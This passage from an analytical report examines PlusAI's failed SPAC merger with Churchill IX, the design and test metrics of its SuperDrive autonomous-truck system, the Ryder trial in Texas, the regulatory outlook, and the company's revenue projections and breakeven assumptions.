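Of the extra $179 million, about $85 million comes from the sponsor's shares and $10 million from the banks' fee. The remaining $84 million arises because the agreement priced PlusAI's 120 million new shares at $10 each, while interest had raised the cash behind each public share to $10.70. Each month of delay added a little more interest and made redemption slightly more attractive.

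Under these assumptions, the $1.38 billion is the same at every redemption rate, because each redemption removes one share and its $10.70. Redemptions still matter to the remaining shareholders because PlusAI needed money to reach its 2027 launch, and a company with $20.7 million is much more likely to have to sell more shares at a low price than one with $297.6 million.

### What the sponsor stood to gain

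If the merger closed, the sponsor would need a share price of about 92 cents to recover the roughly $7.3 million it had invested. At that price, a public shareholder who had chosen not to redeem at $10.70 a share would have lost 91%.

On December 2, the sponsor also agreed to lend Churchill IX up to $1.5 million, which the sponsor could convert into units at $10 each, according to Churchill Capital Corp IX's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025). The loan was due when a merger closed, and without a merger the sponsor had little prospect of getting its money back. Churchill IX's balance sheet shows no such debt at the end of December, but it lists only $2,469 in cash outside the trust, so the company was going to need the money soon.

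Eight weeks after signing the PlusAI agreement, Churchill IX agreed to pay each of its independent directors $75,000 a year. The fee is not a bonus for closing the deal, and it seems a much weaker incentive than the founder shares.

The sponsor promised to vote for the merger, gave up its right to redeem its shares, and waived a right to extra shares that the merger could otherwise have triggered. These commitments made the merger more likely to close but did not bring the sponsor's interests closer to those of public shareholders deciding whether to redeem.

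### From clearance to the first trade

PlusAI's stockholders were almost certain to approve the deal, because holders with enough votes had already committed to do so. Churchill IX could cancel the agreement if PlusAI failed to get its stockholders' written consent within 48 hours of the SEC's decision.

Churchill IX shareholders of record on January 7 were to vote on the merger on February 3. The sponsor controlled about 21.6% of the votes. If every share was voted and a simple majority was enough, the merger needed support from about 36% of the public shares. Cayman companies normally need a two-thirds majority to move to another jurisdiction, which would raise the figure to 57%. Lower turnout would reduce both figures. The vote was probably the easier part, because SPAC shareholders readily approve mergers while redeeming their own shares.

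Redemptions were harder to predict, and PlusAI had little protection against them. The $100 million minimum cash condition no longer applied, although one passage of Churchill Capital Corp IX's annual report still lists it by mistake. The remaining protection was a requirement that Churchill IX have at least $5,000,001 in net tangible assets at closing. Based on its year-end figures, Churchill IX would have needed about $15 million in the trust after redemptions to meet that requirement, and shareholders could have redeemed around 95% of the public shares and still left that much.

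The other conditions were more routine. The antitrust waiting period had to end, and no court or government order could be blocking the merger. Churchill IX could refuse to close if PlusAI's business had seriously deteriorated, or if holders of more than 5% of PlusAI's shares demanded a court valuation of their shares instead of accepting the merger terms.

Nasdaq also had to approve the merged company's shares for listing, even though Churchill IX was already listed, because Nasdaq applies its initial listing standards to a company that merges with a SPAC. Those standards include minimum numbers of shareholders and publicly held shares, so very high redemptions could also have put the approval at risk.

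From February 17, only two weeks after the planned vote, either company could terminate the agreement if the merger had not closed.

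## 2025 and 2026: how the driving system works and what its tests showed

For Churchill IX's shareholders, the value of a stake in PlusAI depended mostly on its driving system, SuperDrive. By the planned vote in February 2026, the company had run the system in an empty truck on a test track and, with safety drivers, on public roads in Texas and Sweden. It also published three readiness figures twice a year.

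### How SuperDrive would handle a closed lane

In its investor presentation, PlusAI divides SuperDrive into a primary driving system of three models, a separate fallback system, and remote support staff. The primary and fallback systems run on computers in the truck. Earlier self-driving software relied heavily on hand-written rules, and PlusAI has replaced many of those hand-written components with neural networks that learn from recorded driving.

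If a truck is doing 65 mph in the right-hand lane of a Texas interstate and roadworks close that lane half a mile ahead, it will reach the cones in about 28 seconds. The details of this example are illustrative, because PlusAI has not published a moment-by-moment account of such a case, but the division of work follows the company's diagram.

The first model, Reasoning, is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. It can read a sign announcing the closure, connect it with the cones and a worker holding a flag, and produce general guidance such as "move left early". Such models tend to be large and slow, which is presumably why PlusAI uses this one for high-level decisions and another for steering.

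That other model, Reflex, is a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. PlusAI calls it end-to-end because it turns sensor data into driving decisions without a chain of hand-written steps. Here it has to locate the cones, predict whether a van in the next lane will leave enough room, and plan a path into the gap, revising the path as the van moves.

The third part, Guardrails, checks the result. Sustainable Truck & Van describes the guardrails as rule-based, so one rule might reject any path that crosses the line of cones or passes too close to the van. A learned model can fail in ways its developers didn't foresee, whereas engineers can inspect fixed rules and test them one at a time. The rules still need accurate information. If Reflex misses a cone and the guardrails rely on what Reflex detects, they will let the bad path through. PlusAI's diagram doesn't show whether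 the guardrails detect objects independently.

If a sensor fails during the lane change, the fallback system, which monitors the primary system, brings the truck to a safe stop, either on the shoulder or by slowing to a halt in its lane. Roadworks often leave no shoulder, and a truck stopped in a live lane is a hazard, so the fallback system may have no good option. It also has to handle a road that turns out to be completely closed.

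The last backup is remote staff, who can look at the situation and help a stopped truck continue, for example when a police officer is waving traffic onto the other carriageway. PlusAI describes this support as a way to handle exceptions and recover from them during early deployments. It would be a poor defence against a sudden emergency, because a truck at 65 mph covers about 95 feet every second and the remote worker depends on a mobile connection.

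### An empty truck on a test track

In April 2025 PlusAI, then calling itself Plus, announced that it had tested SuperDrive with no person in the truck and no remote intervention (Plus, 2025). The tests took place on a closed 7.5-mile course in Ohio, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Plus Touts Driverless Safety Maneuver Testing Milestone* (2025). Transport Topics' *Plus Removes Driver for Unmanned Truck Test on Closed Course* reports that the course was part of the TRC proving grounds in East Liberty and that the vehicle was an International LT tractor with a trailer.

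The truck pulled over to the shoulder, stopped in its lane and drove through mock construction zones. Engineers also simulated failures of sensors, software and other components to see how the fallback system would react. According to Shchedrina's *Plus completes driver-out autonomous truck testing*, the system is meant to switch on the hazard lights, assess its surroundings, pull over and stop, in that order.

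Tim Daly, the chief architect, said that nothing went wrong and that it was the first time the company had operated with nobody in the truck. He presumably meant the first time for SuperDrive or for the American company, since Plus had run a driverless truck near Shanghai by 2021.

Plus didn't publish the number of runs, the hours or the speeds, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The company said the truck responded reliably once the fallback system "identifies and confirms an issue", so the result covers only faults that the system detects. Tests with planted faults give little information about a harder problem for any self-driving vehicle, which is a model that misreads the road while every sensor and computer appears to be working.

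Still, the tests were a necessary step. Liu, the chief executive, expected to run driverless pilot programs in 2026 and launch commercially in 2027, according to FleetOwner's *Plus's autonomous tech passes first driverless tests* (2025).

### Three readiness measures

In July 2025, eight weeks after signing the Churchill IX agreement, PlusAI (2025) introduced three measures of SuperDrive's progress towards a launch in Texas. Two of them have a simple formula:

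autonomous miles percentage = miles under full autonomous control ÷ total miles SuperDrive drives on a specified route

remote assistance free trips = autonomous trips with no human intervention ÷ all autonomous trips on a specified route

An intervention by the safety driver or a remote operator counts against both measures. A trip counts as free of assistance only if SuperDrive keeps full control from departure to arrival.

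The third measure, safety case readiness, is PlusAI's own estimate, as a percentage, of how complete and mature its safety case is. The measure has no published formula. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and aircraft and nuclear plant developers have long relied on them. PlusAI's starts with the claim that SuperDrive meets the requirements for safe operation on public roads. It divides this into narrower claims about how the company analyses hazards, designs the system, tests it, improves it with data, and manages it after release. Each claim needs evidence, such as test reports or a cybersecurity plan.

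PlusAI issued its figures for the second half of 2025 on January 8, 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), four days before the SEC declared the merger filing effective. *PlusAI reports improved KPIs ahead of 2027 commercial launch* gives more precise values for the previous half-year. PlusAI (2026) published the latest figures on August 10.

| Period | Safety case readiness | Autonomous miles | Trips without assistance |
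| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2024 | 75% | 97% | 69% |
| First half of 2025 | 86.1% | 98.6% | 76.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 90.1% | 99.2% | 79.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 93.4% | 99.8% | 85.2% |
| Target for launch | 100% | none published | more than 90% |

All three have risen every time. Safety case readiness gained about 11 points in the first interval, then 4, then 3.3. If it keeps gaining 3.3 points every six months, it will reach 100% in mid-2027, which fits PlusAI's forecast. This projection assumes the remaining evidence is no harder to produce than the most recent, but it could easily be harder, since developers tend to finish the straightforward parts first.

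A readiness of 93.4% also doesn't mean that the truck is 93.4% as safe as it needs to be. A single missing piece of evidence, for example about pedestrians on the highway, could matter more than dozens of completed ones. PlusAI calculates the figure itself. Its *Our Commitment to Safety* contains the top three levels of the claims, so outsiders can see how the argument fits together but not how the company scores it. The measure applies to a defined set of driving conditions, so a company that adds night driving has more to prove.

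The other two figures measure different aspects of the same driving. In the first half of 2026, people drove only 0.2% of the miles but intervened in nearly 15% of the trips. Many short interventions can leave the mileage figure almost unchanged. Taking the wheel for 200 yards to avoid a collision also lowers that figure by the same amount as taking it for 200 yards to get around a parked car.

At the launch target of just over 90%, a fleet of 1,000 trucks each making one trip a day would need help on up to 100 trips a day. PlusAI's figure combines cases where a remote worker confirms that a stopped truck may proceed with cases where a safety driver intervenes suddenly. The rate may be acceptable if most of the help is remote confirmation, but many sudden interventions would be a serious problem because there will be no safety driver after launch.

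PlusAI's definition of the trip measure has also varied. Its August release defines it as the percentage of trips completed "without remote operator intervention" and omits the safety driver, whom the definition on its safety page still mentions. The omission is probably loose drafting, but under the literal August wording, a trip would count as a success even if the safety driver had taken over.

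### One truck between Laredo and Temple

The best public evidence from ordinary freight work comes from a trial with Ryder, a large trucking and logistics company, and the truck maker International. The truck makes a daily round trip of about 600 miles on Interstate 35 between Ryder warehouses in Laredo, on the Mexican border, and Temple, north of Austin. PlusAI reported in its investor presentation that the truck had completed more than 125 runs and 75,000 miles.

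PlusAI dates the start of the trial to September 2025, but Transport Topics' *Ryder Revealed as Initial Autonomous Fleet for International* gives November, citing James Cooper, International's head of autonomous solutions. PlusAI is probably counting from the start of a wider programme. Trucking Dive reports that International and PlusAI launched trials between Laredo and Dallas in September and that the work with Ryder expanded on them. The number of runs also fits November better. If the count stops on June 1, the general date for the presentation's data, 125 runs since early November come to about four a week, or nearly one every working day.

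The route is long for one driver. US rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving a day, so covering 600 miles in a single shift requires an average of about 55 mph. The route also has a lot of construction, and Amisha Vadalia, who leads commercialization at PlusAI, told FreightWaves that carriers find it hard to staff (*International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane*).

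International owns and operates the trucks through its own licensed trucking company and employs the safety drivers. Ryder supplies the freight, and it kept its normal schedules. In International Motors' *International Launches Level 4 Autonomous Fleet Trial on Live Freight Lane* (2026), the truck maker reports these early results:

- 100% of deliveries arrived on time.
- SuperDrive covered 92% of the route, with a safety driver supervising.
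- Inspections before each trip took less than 30 minutes.
- Fuel efficiency improved, by an amount that International has not disclosed.

Seth deVlugt, who manages Ryder's work on autonomous vehicles, said the trucks had met expectations. Ryder plans to continue the trial through later software releases and hasn't set an end date.

This is useful evidence that a carrier can fit such a truck into its existing work. But only one tractor was running the Ryder route in March 2026, and a human on board could take over whenever the software could not drive. The perfect delivery record therefore reflects the truck's mechanical reliability and good planning at least as much as the software.

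International had 12 tractors available and said that trials with other carriers, which it did not name, were under way. PlusAI's presentation mentions Texas trials with a "Top 10 for-hire carrier". This may well be Ryder, which ranks sixth on Transport Topics' list of for-hire carriers, rather than another customer.

### How 92% and 99.2% can both be true

PlusAI reported that SuperDrive drove 99.2% of miles autonomously in the second half of 2025, while International reported 92% "autonomous route coverage" on the Ryder route. International doesn't define that term, but the two figures probably have different denominators.

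PlusAI's original definition divides by the distance that SuperDrive drives, which may leave out sections where the plan is for a human to drive. On a 600-mile run, suppose the safety driver handles 43.5 miles by plan, and SuperDrive takes the other 556.5. The safety driver then steps in for 4.5 of those miles, which leaves 552 miles of autonomous driving:

- 552 ÷ 600 = 92% of the whole route
- 552 ÷ 556.5 = 99.2% of the part assigned to SuperDrive

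A human may be scheduled to drive part of the route because the trial runs from warehouse to warehouse, without special terminals next to the highway, so each trip includes some local streets. Construction zones on the highway are another possible reason. Darkness may also have played a part, because SuperDrive wasn't yet driving the route at night in March, and a December day in central Texas is shorter than an 11-hour shift.

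The figures may also cover different routes and dates. PlusAI's percentages are for half-years and for routes it doesn't name, while International described initial results from one lane. If PlusAI's August release used the simpler definition (the share of miles driven autonomously during commercial operations), different routes or dates would have to explain most of the gap.

PlusAI also reported that 79% of its trips needed no assistance. But if a human drove 8% of every Ryder run, none of those runs could count as autonomous from warehouse to warehouse. Either the unassisted trips start and end at the edge of the area where SuperDrive is meant to work, or they come mostly from other routes.

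The 92% figure is more informative for a fleet that wants to remove the driver, because a truck that needs a person for 48 of 600 miles must either have that person get on board somewhere or have a second truck take over the trailer. PlusAI's presentation for the third quarter of 2026 still shows the figure from March, so the effect of later software on the Ryder route isn't public.

### Why these miles reveal little about crashes

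Both percentages show whether the system or a person was driving, not the risk of a crash. A truck can drive autonomously right up to a collision, and a low percentage might only reflect cautious safety drivers who take over early.

The distance is also too short. Even if the Ryder truck had no crashes in 75,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one crash every 25,000 miles. This follows from a standard rule of thumb that, with no crashes, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range is three divided by the number of miles. The rate would also apply only to driving with a safety driver there to prevent crashes.

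Fatal crashes are much rarer, at roughly one for every 60 million miles driven by large trucks in the US. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.1 fatal crashes over 7 million miles, the amount of driving data PlusAI has collected since it began. To show at 95% confidence that SuperDrive was no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash. International's 12 tractors, each covering 600 miles on 250 days a year, would need about 100 years to drive that far.

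No developer can wait that long, so PlusAI needs a safety case that draws on simulation and engineering analysis as well as road miles. Replaying every safety driver's takeover in simulation, to estimate how many would have ended in a crash without the takeover, would provide useful evidence. PlusAI has a simulator that could probably do this, but the company's half-yearly updates contain no such estimate.

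### SuperDrive 6.0 and the missing driver-out pilots

On March 5, 2026, PlusAI said that version 6.0 of SuperDrive would bring night driving and better handling of construction zones to customer routes within weeks. At the end of the month, Cooper told Transport Topics that International was still validating night driving and had not yet added it to Ryder's daily runs. PlusAI's August update lists version 6.0 among the releases from the first half of the year.

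Night driving is essential to the product because much of the commercial argument for a driverless truck is that it can keep going when a human would have to rest. A truck that stops at sunset loses most of that advantage. Construction zones matter because a driverless truck has nobody to take over when it meets one unexpectedly.

PlusAI and International planned to remove people from the cab in stages. Vadalia said in FreightWaves' *International and PlusAI launch driverless truck fleet trials in Texas* that trucks start with a safety driver and a second person in the right-hand seat, then run with the safety driver alone, and finally run with no one in the cab.

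By early December 2026 PlusAI had not announced a public-road run without a safety driver, and its August list of achievements doesn't include one. The commercial plan in its presentation lists driver-out tests in 2025, then "expanding Texas commercial operations", then the driverless launch in 2027. The plan omits the driver-out pilots that Liu had planned for 2026. PlusAI may still intend to run them shortly before the launch, but that would leave less time to deal with any problems found.

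PlusAI announced a project in Spain with the logistics company Sesé and the regional government of Aragon, and described the project's trucks as the first autonomous trucks in Southern Europe. It also planned for truck makers to begin fleet trials in Europe during 2026.

### The truck has to be ready too

Besides finishing the safety case, PlusAI needs a truck that can survive a mechanical failure with nobody on board. If the power steering fails in an ordinary truck, the driver can pull harder on the wheel. A driverless truck needs backup braking, steering and electrical power that its computers can switch to immediately. PlusAI said the truck in the Ohio tests had redundant sensors and computers, but said nothing about its brakes or steering.

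The schedule may depend more on this redundancy than on the software. FreightWaves reports that International expects to have a fully certified base vehicle with the redundancy by the end of 2027. Cooper expects driverless fleets supported by truck makers to really begin to grow in 2028, and to scale more broadly in the 2030s. In the same article, Vadalia called commercialization "a matter of months" away and expected PlusAI to be able to remove the driver shortly.

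Both could be right if PlusAI completes its safety case in mid-2027 and International finishes the truck a few months later. A 2027 launch would probably then mean a small number of trucks near the end of the year. The companies could perhaps start earlier with pre-production vehicles, though that would fit poorly with PlusAI's promise of factory-built trucks. Any delay at International would push a full launch into 2028. PlusAI controls only part of this timetable, so more money from a stock-market listing could not guarantee the date.

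### Permission in Texas, California and Washington

Texas is the easiest place to begin. The state has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and PlusAI's competitor Aurora began driverless freight runs there in 2025. A newer state law requires companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before operating them commercially. International operates the trucks in the current trial, so it would presumably have to apply if that arrangement continued.

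California is further behind. According to PlusAI's presentation, the state recently began to allow driverless commercial use of the heaviest trucks once companies have done substantial testing with a safety driver. Companies have started that testing. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026) describes Kodiak AI's runs between Fresno and Los Angeles under the new rules, with a safety driver. PlusAI doesn't need California to launch in Texas, but would need it to offer driverless runs from Texas to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach.

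Other states are still writing their rules. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and litigation as companies move from testing to deployment. Rules that differ along a route are a particular problem for long-haul trucking, where removing the driver should save the most money.

Federal rules do not currently prevent a Texas launch. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration concluded in 2018 that its safety regulations don't require a human driver. An old rule requires the driver of a stopped truck to place warning triangles on the road, which is impossible for a truck with no one aboard. The Transportation Department has granted a temporary waiver that allows flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act*.

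The bill of that name, H.R. 8870, would settle both points in law. It is a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill, mostly about roads and transit. It also contains the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Rep. Fong's office, which promoted the provisions, says they would override state laws that require a human driver in Level 4 trucks and would write the 2018 interpretation into statute. The bill would also make the beacons permanently legal.

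In return, manufacturers of these trucks would take on the legal duties of a driver, and the Transportation Department would have two years to finalize national performance standards, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*. The legal duties could matter a great deal to PlusAI's partners, because a truck maker that is legally responsible for the driving has a strong reason to delay until it trusts the software.

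The bill has not become law, and the full House never passed it, despite what the title chosen by Peters and colleagues suggests. The House transportation committee approved it on May 22, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), but a month later it had stalled, partly over highway funding and a rail safety amendment. Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026) reported then that senators had not formally considered a bill of their own.

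Congress instead extended existing transportation programmes through December 11, 2026, according to AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding*. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, counted fewer than 20 working days between the November elections and the new Congress and thought a House vote in that period unlikely. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins lapses and has to be reintroduced.

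The driverless-truck provisions could well return. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House committee from January, has said he won't start from scratch. Campaigners want him to abandon the bill, and Wilson reports objections that it would weaken truck safety standards and speed up the deployment of untested vehicles. The committee had approved it with only one "no" vote from each party, which suggests the bill faces less opposition inside Congress than outside.

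Even if Congress passed the same provisions early in 2027, the national standards would be due in 2029 under the two-year deadline. PlusAI would therefore have to launch under Texas law and existing federal rules, and it would depend on the beacon waiver. If the waiver lapsed before the new law took effect, someone would have to drive out to every stopped truck to set up the triangles.

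## January to September 2026: revenue, costs and projected income per truck

PlusAI can't collect fees from driverless trucks until they go on sale. The financial plan it showed investors in 2026 relied on HyperFoundry, its data and tools business, to support the company until then, and on truck fees for nearly all later growth.

### Who pays for each mile

PlusAI calls its planned pricing Driver-as-a-Service. A trucking company would buy a truck with SuperDrive installed, then pay the truck maker a fee for every mile the software drives. The truck maker would pass part of that fee to PlusAI.

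In its September presentation, PlusAI sets the fee at $0.85 a mile, compared with $1.03 for a human driver, a figure from the American Transportation Research Institute, which tracks truck operating costs. PlusAI estimates that the truck maker would keep about $160,000 a year for each truck and PlusAI would get about $40,000.

PlusAI also tells investors that autonomy can cut a fleet's operating costs by more than 40%, because the driver accounts for $1.03 of the average $2.34 cost per mile. That estimate excludes the new fee of $0.85 a mile. With the fee included, a fleet would save 18 cents a mile, or about 8%.

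PlusAI expects a fleet's annual profit per truck to rise from about $18,000 to more than $84,000. Most of the gain, roughly $50,000, depends on each truck driving nearly three times the 86,000 or so miles that a truck with a human driver covers in a year. Saving 18 cents a mile without the extra distance would add only about $15,500.

### What TRATON, Iveco and Hyundai have promised

TRATON, which delivered 305,500 vehicles in 2025, matters most to the plan. In 2024 it chose SuperDrive as its system for highway driving, after evaluating developers for several years.

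On January 26, 2026, two weeks after the SEC declared the Churchill IX filing effective, TRATON and PlusAI announced a larger partnership. TRATON would provide up to $25 million for research and development and nominate a director once PlusAI was listed. It could also earn warrants as revenue from the first deployments reached certain milestones. In the announcement's headline points, the companies wrote that TRATON "commits" the money, but further down they explained that these terms were non-binding and that they were still negotiating a definitive agreement. Volkswagen Group, TRATON's parent, published the same caveat. Trans.info treated the announcement as closer cooperation and not yet a final decision to bring the trucks to market.

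PlusAI called the research money "non-dilutive", meaning that TRATON would not receive shares for it. The warrants in the same package could still dilute other shareholders, but TRATON would earn them only as trucks brought in revenue, so most shareholders would probably accept the dilution.

The Italian truck maker Iveco is PlusAI's partner in the Spanish tests, according to Transport Topics' *PlusAI Moves a Step Closer to Going Public*. Hyundai's project is an autonomous version of its XCIENT, a heavy truck powered by hydrogen fuel cells. Only TRATON's trucks have a target launch year, 2027. In August PlusAI (2026) also reported new partnerships in Europe and Japan.

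PlusAI describes these arrangements to investors as contracted distribution. A distribution contract gives PlusAI access to factories and dealers, but it doesn't oblige a truck maker to build a certain number of trucks or a fleet to buy them. The presentation lists no minimum order from any of the three truck makers.

### How PlusAI gets to $1 billion

The company's estimate of annual income starts with how far one truck would drive itself:

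autonomous miles = operating hours × average speed × share of miles driven autonomously

PlusAI assumes that each truck covers 238,140 miles a year, which is 7,560 hours multiplied by 42 mph and by 75%. At $0.85 a mile, a fleet would pay about $202,000 a year per truck. PlusAI's projected income of $40,000 a year per truck is about a fifth of that, or 17 cents a mile. The company projects 25,000 trucks for 2031, which would bring in $1 billion a year at that rate.

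PlusAI calls the $40,000 in recurring revenue per truck "contracted" on one slide, but on others it describes its per-truck figures as illustrative internal estimates. Both descriptions could be accurate if a contract fixes PlusAI's rate per mile but guarantees no revenue, and PlusAI has estimated the miles.

### Nearly 21 hours a day, all year

At 7,560 hours a year, a truck would average 20.7 hours a day, the equivalent of 24 hours a day for 315 days. Trucks have to refuel, load, pass inspections, go in for repairs and sometimes wait for freight.

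The average speed may already allow for time spent standing still, since PlusAI calls these hours "available" and 42 mph is slow for a highway truck. A truck moving at 60 mph would cover the same distance in about 14.5 hours a day, which seems mechanically possible once the 11-hour limit on human drivers no longer applies.

Finding enough freight could be harder. The 238,140 miles are only the three-quarters driven autonomously, so the truck would drive 317,520 miles in total. A truck on the Ryder route would have to make about ten round trips a week to cover that distance, compared with roughly four during the trial. Ryder would need enough loads in both directions for those trips, and warehouse staff to handle them at night.

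A person would also have to drive the remaining 79,380 miles. At 42 mph, that would take 1,890 hours a year, close to a full-time job for each truck. It isn't clear whether PlusAI counted those wages when it estimated the fleet's profit.

The estimate's assumption of 75% coverage by SuperDrive is conservative compared with the Ryder route, where International reported 92%. At 92%, with the other assumptions unchanged, PlusAI would earn about $49,000 per truck.

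PlusAI's fee is just under 17 cents a mile throughout the table, while the mileage and the number of trucks vary. The second row assumes one 600-mile round trip on 250 days a year, with SuperDrive driving 92% of the distance. The third assumes an ordinary truck's annual mileage, with the software driving all of it.

| Use of each truck | Autonomous miles a year | PlusAI's income per truck | 25,000 trucks | 10,000 trucks | 2,500 trucks |
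| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlusAI's assumptions | 238,140 | $40,000 | $1 billion | $400 million | $100 million |
| Ryder route, 250 days | 138,000 | $23,200 | $580 million | $232 million | $58 million |
| Ordinary truck's mileage | 86,000 | $14,400 | $361 million | $144 million | $36 million |

Competition could also push the price down. If the fleet's fee fell to 60 cents and PlusAI still got a fifth of it, its income per truck in the first row would be about $28,000.

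The number of trucks is probably the weakest assumption, because PlusAI would have to go from a launch in 2027 to 25,000 trucks in 2031. International expects substantial growth to begin only in 2028, which fits 10,000 trucks in 2031 better than 25,000, and may fit 2,500 better still. Factory capacity shouldn't be the obstacle, since TRATON and Iveco together sold about 817,000 vehicles in 2024 and 2025, although many of those were too small for SuperDrive.

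With 10,000 trucks on the Ryder pattern, PlusAI would take in less than a quarter of its $1 billion estimate. That could still be a good business. PlusAI expects long-term gross margins of at least 85%, which would give it about $197 million in gross profit to cover operating expenses. It estimates those expenses at $77 million for 2027. With 2,500 trucks on the same pattern, gross profit would not cover them.

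### The first $25 million from HyperFoundry

Through HyperFoundry, PlusAI sells the by-products of building SuperDrive. The data offering was already on sale in 2026, and PlusAI planned to add its driving models in the second half of the year and its simulator in 2027.

PlusAI recorded the data over 200,000 hours of driving in the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan. Customers can buy the raw sensor recordings or have PlusAI collect new ones. They can also buy scenes with lanes and objects labelled by PlusAI, or labels that record the reasoning behind a manoeuvre, which developers use to train models that connect images, language and driving. PlusAI also turns recorded roads into 3D scenes for simulators, which it says costs 45% to 70% less than building them by hand.

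The recordings are an attractive product in principle, because PlusAI has already paid to collect them and can sell many of them more than once. Its intended buyers include vehicle makers, their suppliers, AI laboratories and robotics companies. PlusAI estimates the opportunity at $50 million to $100 million a year.

On an investor call on April 7, PlusAI described its first $25 million as a sale to a customer, which the September presentation identifies as TRATON. Under the Autonomy Acceleration Program Agreement, PlusAI supplied data, tools and services for TRATON's L2+ programme, which develops advanced driver assistance for trucks with a human at the wheel. PlusAI had already recognized the full $25 million as revenue, which under accounting rules means it had delivered what the contract required. This was the only definitive HyperFoundry agreement it had signed.

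TRATON has chosen SuperDrive for its own trucks, which gives it a reason to keep PlusAI in business. Its purchase of the data is therefore weaker evidence of general demand than the same purchase by an unconnected company would be, though TRATON may well have needed the data and paid a fair price.

### Is this the money TRATON pledged in January?

The research pledge and PlusAI's $25 million of contracted revenue match in amount and involve the same companies. The timing is also consistent with their being the same money, because the parties were negotiating a definitive agreement in late January and PlusAI dates the contracted revenue to March 26. The September presentation does not mention the pledge, though a separate $25 million from well-known truck brands would have been an obvious thing to show investors.

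The stated purposes differ, however. The January money was for developing SuperDrive, fitting it to TRATON's trucks, expanding the safety case and preparing for commercial service. The later contract was for driver assistance, and TRATON was paying for what PlusAI delivered. Funding of "up to $25 million" also differs from a contract worth $25 million.

The two companies could have turned the January proposal into a purchase while they negotiated. They could also have signed the sale separately and either left the research deal unfinished or dropped it when the Churchill IX merger collapsed. The public documents don't show which happened. The matching amounts make the first explanation somewhat more likely, but the change from a driverless system to driver assistance is too large to dismiss as loose wording.

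One payment of $25 million is the safe assumption when estimating PlusAI's resources. The January terms were non-binding, so PlusAI could not have counted on a second payment even if the two arrangements were separate.

### What "approaching breakeven" assumes

HyperFoundry became more important after the Churchill IX deal ended. FleetOwner's *PlusAI and SPAC partner spike merger plan* describes PlusAI shifting towards near-term revenue from AI tools while putting off its reliance on the public markets. PlusAI said its existing investors still supported its plans, according to FreightWaves' *PlusAI terminates SPAC deal with Churchill Capital IX*.

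The September presentation includes actual spending for two years and forecasts for two more. The table shows these figures, and the difference calculated from them, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | 37 | 52 | 51 | 56 |
| Sales and administration | 16 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Total operating expenses (rounded) | 54 | 70 | 71 | 77 |
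| HyperFoundry revenue target | – | – | 40–50 | 50–100 or more |
| Revenue minus expenses | – | – | −31 to −21 | −27 to +23 |

PlusAI describes its 2026 cash flow as "approaching breakeven" and expects it to turn positive in 2027. According to a footnote, both assume the top of the HyperFoundry range. Even at the top of that range, revenue of $50 million would leave PlusAI $21 million short in 2026. It needs $77 million to cover its 2027 expenses, equivalent to about three TRATON contracts in one year. The midpoint of the 2027 range is $75 million, which is $2 million too little.

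The expense figures exclude stock-based pay, which was $4.1 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. They cover only research, sales and administration, so they also exclude interest and the direct cost of serving HyperFoundry customers.

After the TRATON contract, PlusAI needed another $15 million to $25 million of business to reach its 2026 target of $40 million to $50 million. Lee (2026), in *Self-driving firm PlusAI to go public via Yorkville SPAC merger*, reports this as a target for contracted revenue, so a contract signed in December would count in full even if PlusAI delivered the data and was paid in 2027. Elsewhere in the presentation, PlusAI gives the same range as expected revenue for 2026, which is a harder target to meet.

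The outcomes for 2026 and 2027 together differ widely:

- At the top of both ranges, revenue exceeds the listed expenses by $2 million.
- At the bottom of both ranges, PlusAI falls $58 million short.
- If HyperFoundry sells nothing after the TRATON contract, the gap is $123 million.

Fees from SuperDrive would hardly change this before 2028. A hundred trucks working for a full year would bring in $4 million on PlusAI's assumptions, and the company may have far fewer trucks than that in 2027. Troy Rillo, chief executive of Texas Ventures III, told investors that PlusAI's operations and the money from the new merger should fund the company through 2027, according to Trucking Dive. International expects to finish certifying its base truck at the end of that year, so PlusAI could need more money just as its main product goes on sale.

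PlusAI would need about 2,260 trucks for SuperDrive alone to cover expenses at the 2027 level, assuming an 85% gross margin and the company's own mileage figure, or about 3,900 trucks on the Ryder pattern. The company seems likely to raise money again after 2027 unless HyperFoundry grows roughly as planned.

PlusAI also compares its 2026 target with expected revenue of about $15 million at one competitor and $9.5 million at Kodiak. The comparison makes PlusAI look better than it should, because its target consists of HyperFoundry sales, with nothing from driverless trucks. Liu told investors in September that generating revenue had proved the technology works. The TRATON sale is good evidence that PlusAI's data and tools are useful, but not that SuperDrive is ready to drive without a human.

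### Losses and weak financial controls

PlusAI has made net losses since it was founded and warns investors to expect more "for the foreseeable future". This seems at odds with its projection of positive cash flow in 2027, but a company can have positive cash flow while making a net loss, for example because customers pay in advance or because some expenses, such as stock awards, use no cash. Companies also write risk warnings more cautiously than sales slides, which are meant to persuade.

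The presentation gives no annual net loss, and its estimate of PlusAI's cash after the new merger leaves out the company's existing cash and debt. These omissions matter because $20 million of existing debt would offset much of the gain from a successful year at HyperFoundry. Equibles' *TVA · Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp · Documents* lists October 9 as the date Texas Ventures III filed its Form S-4, which should contain audited figures.

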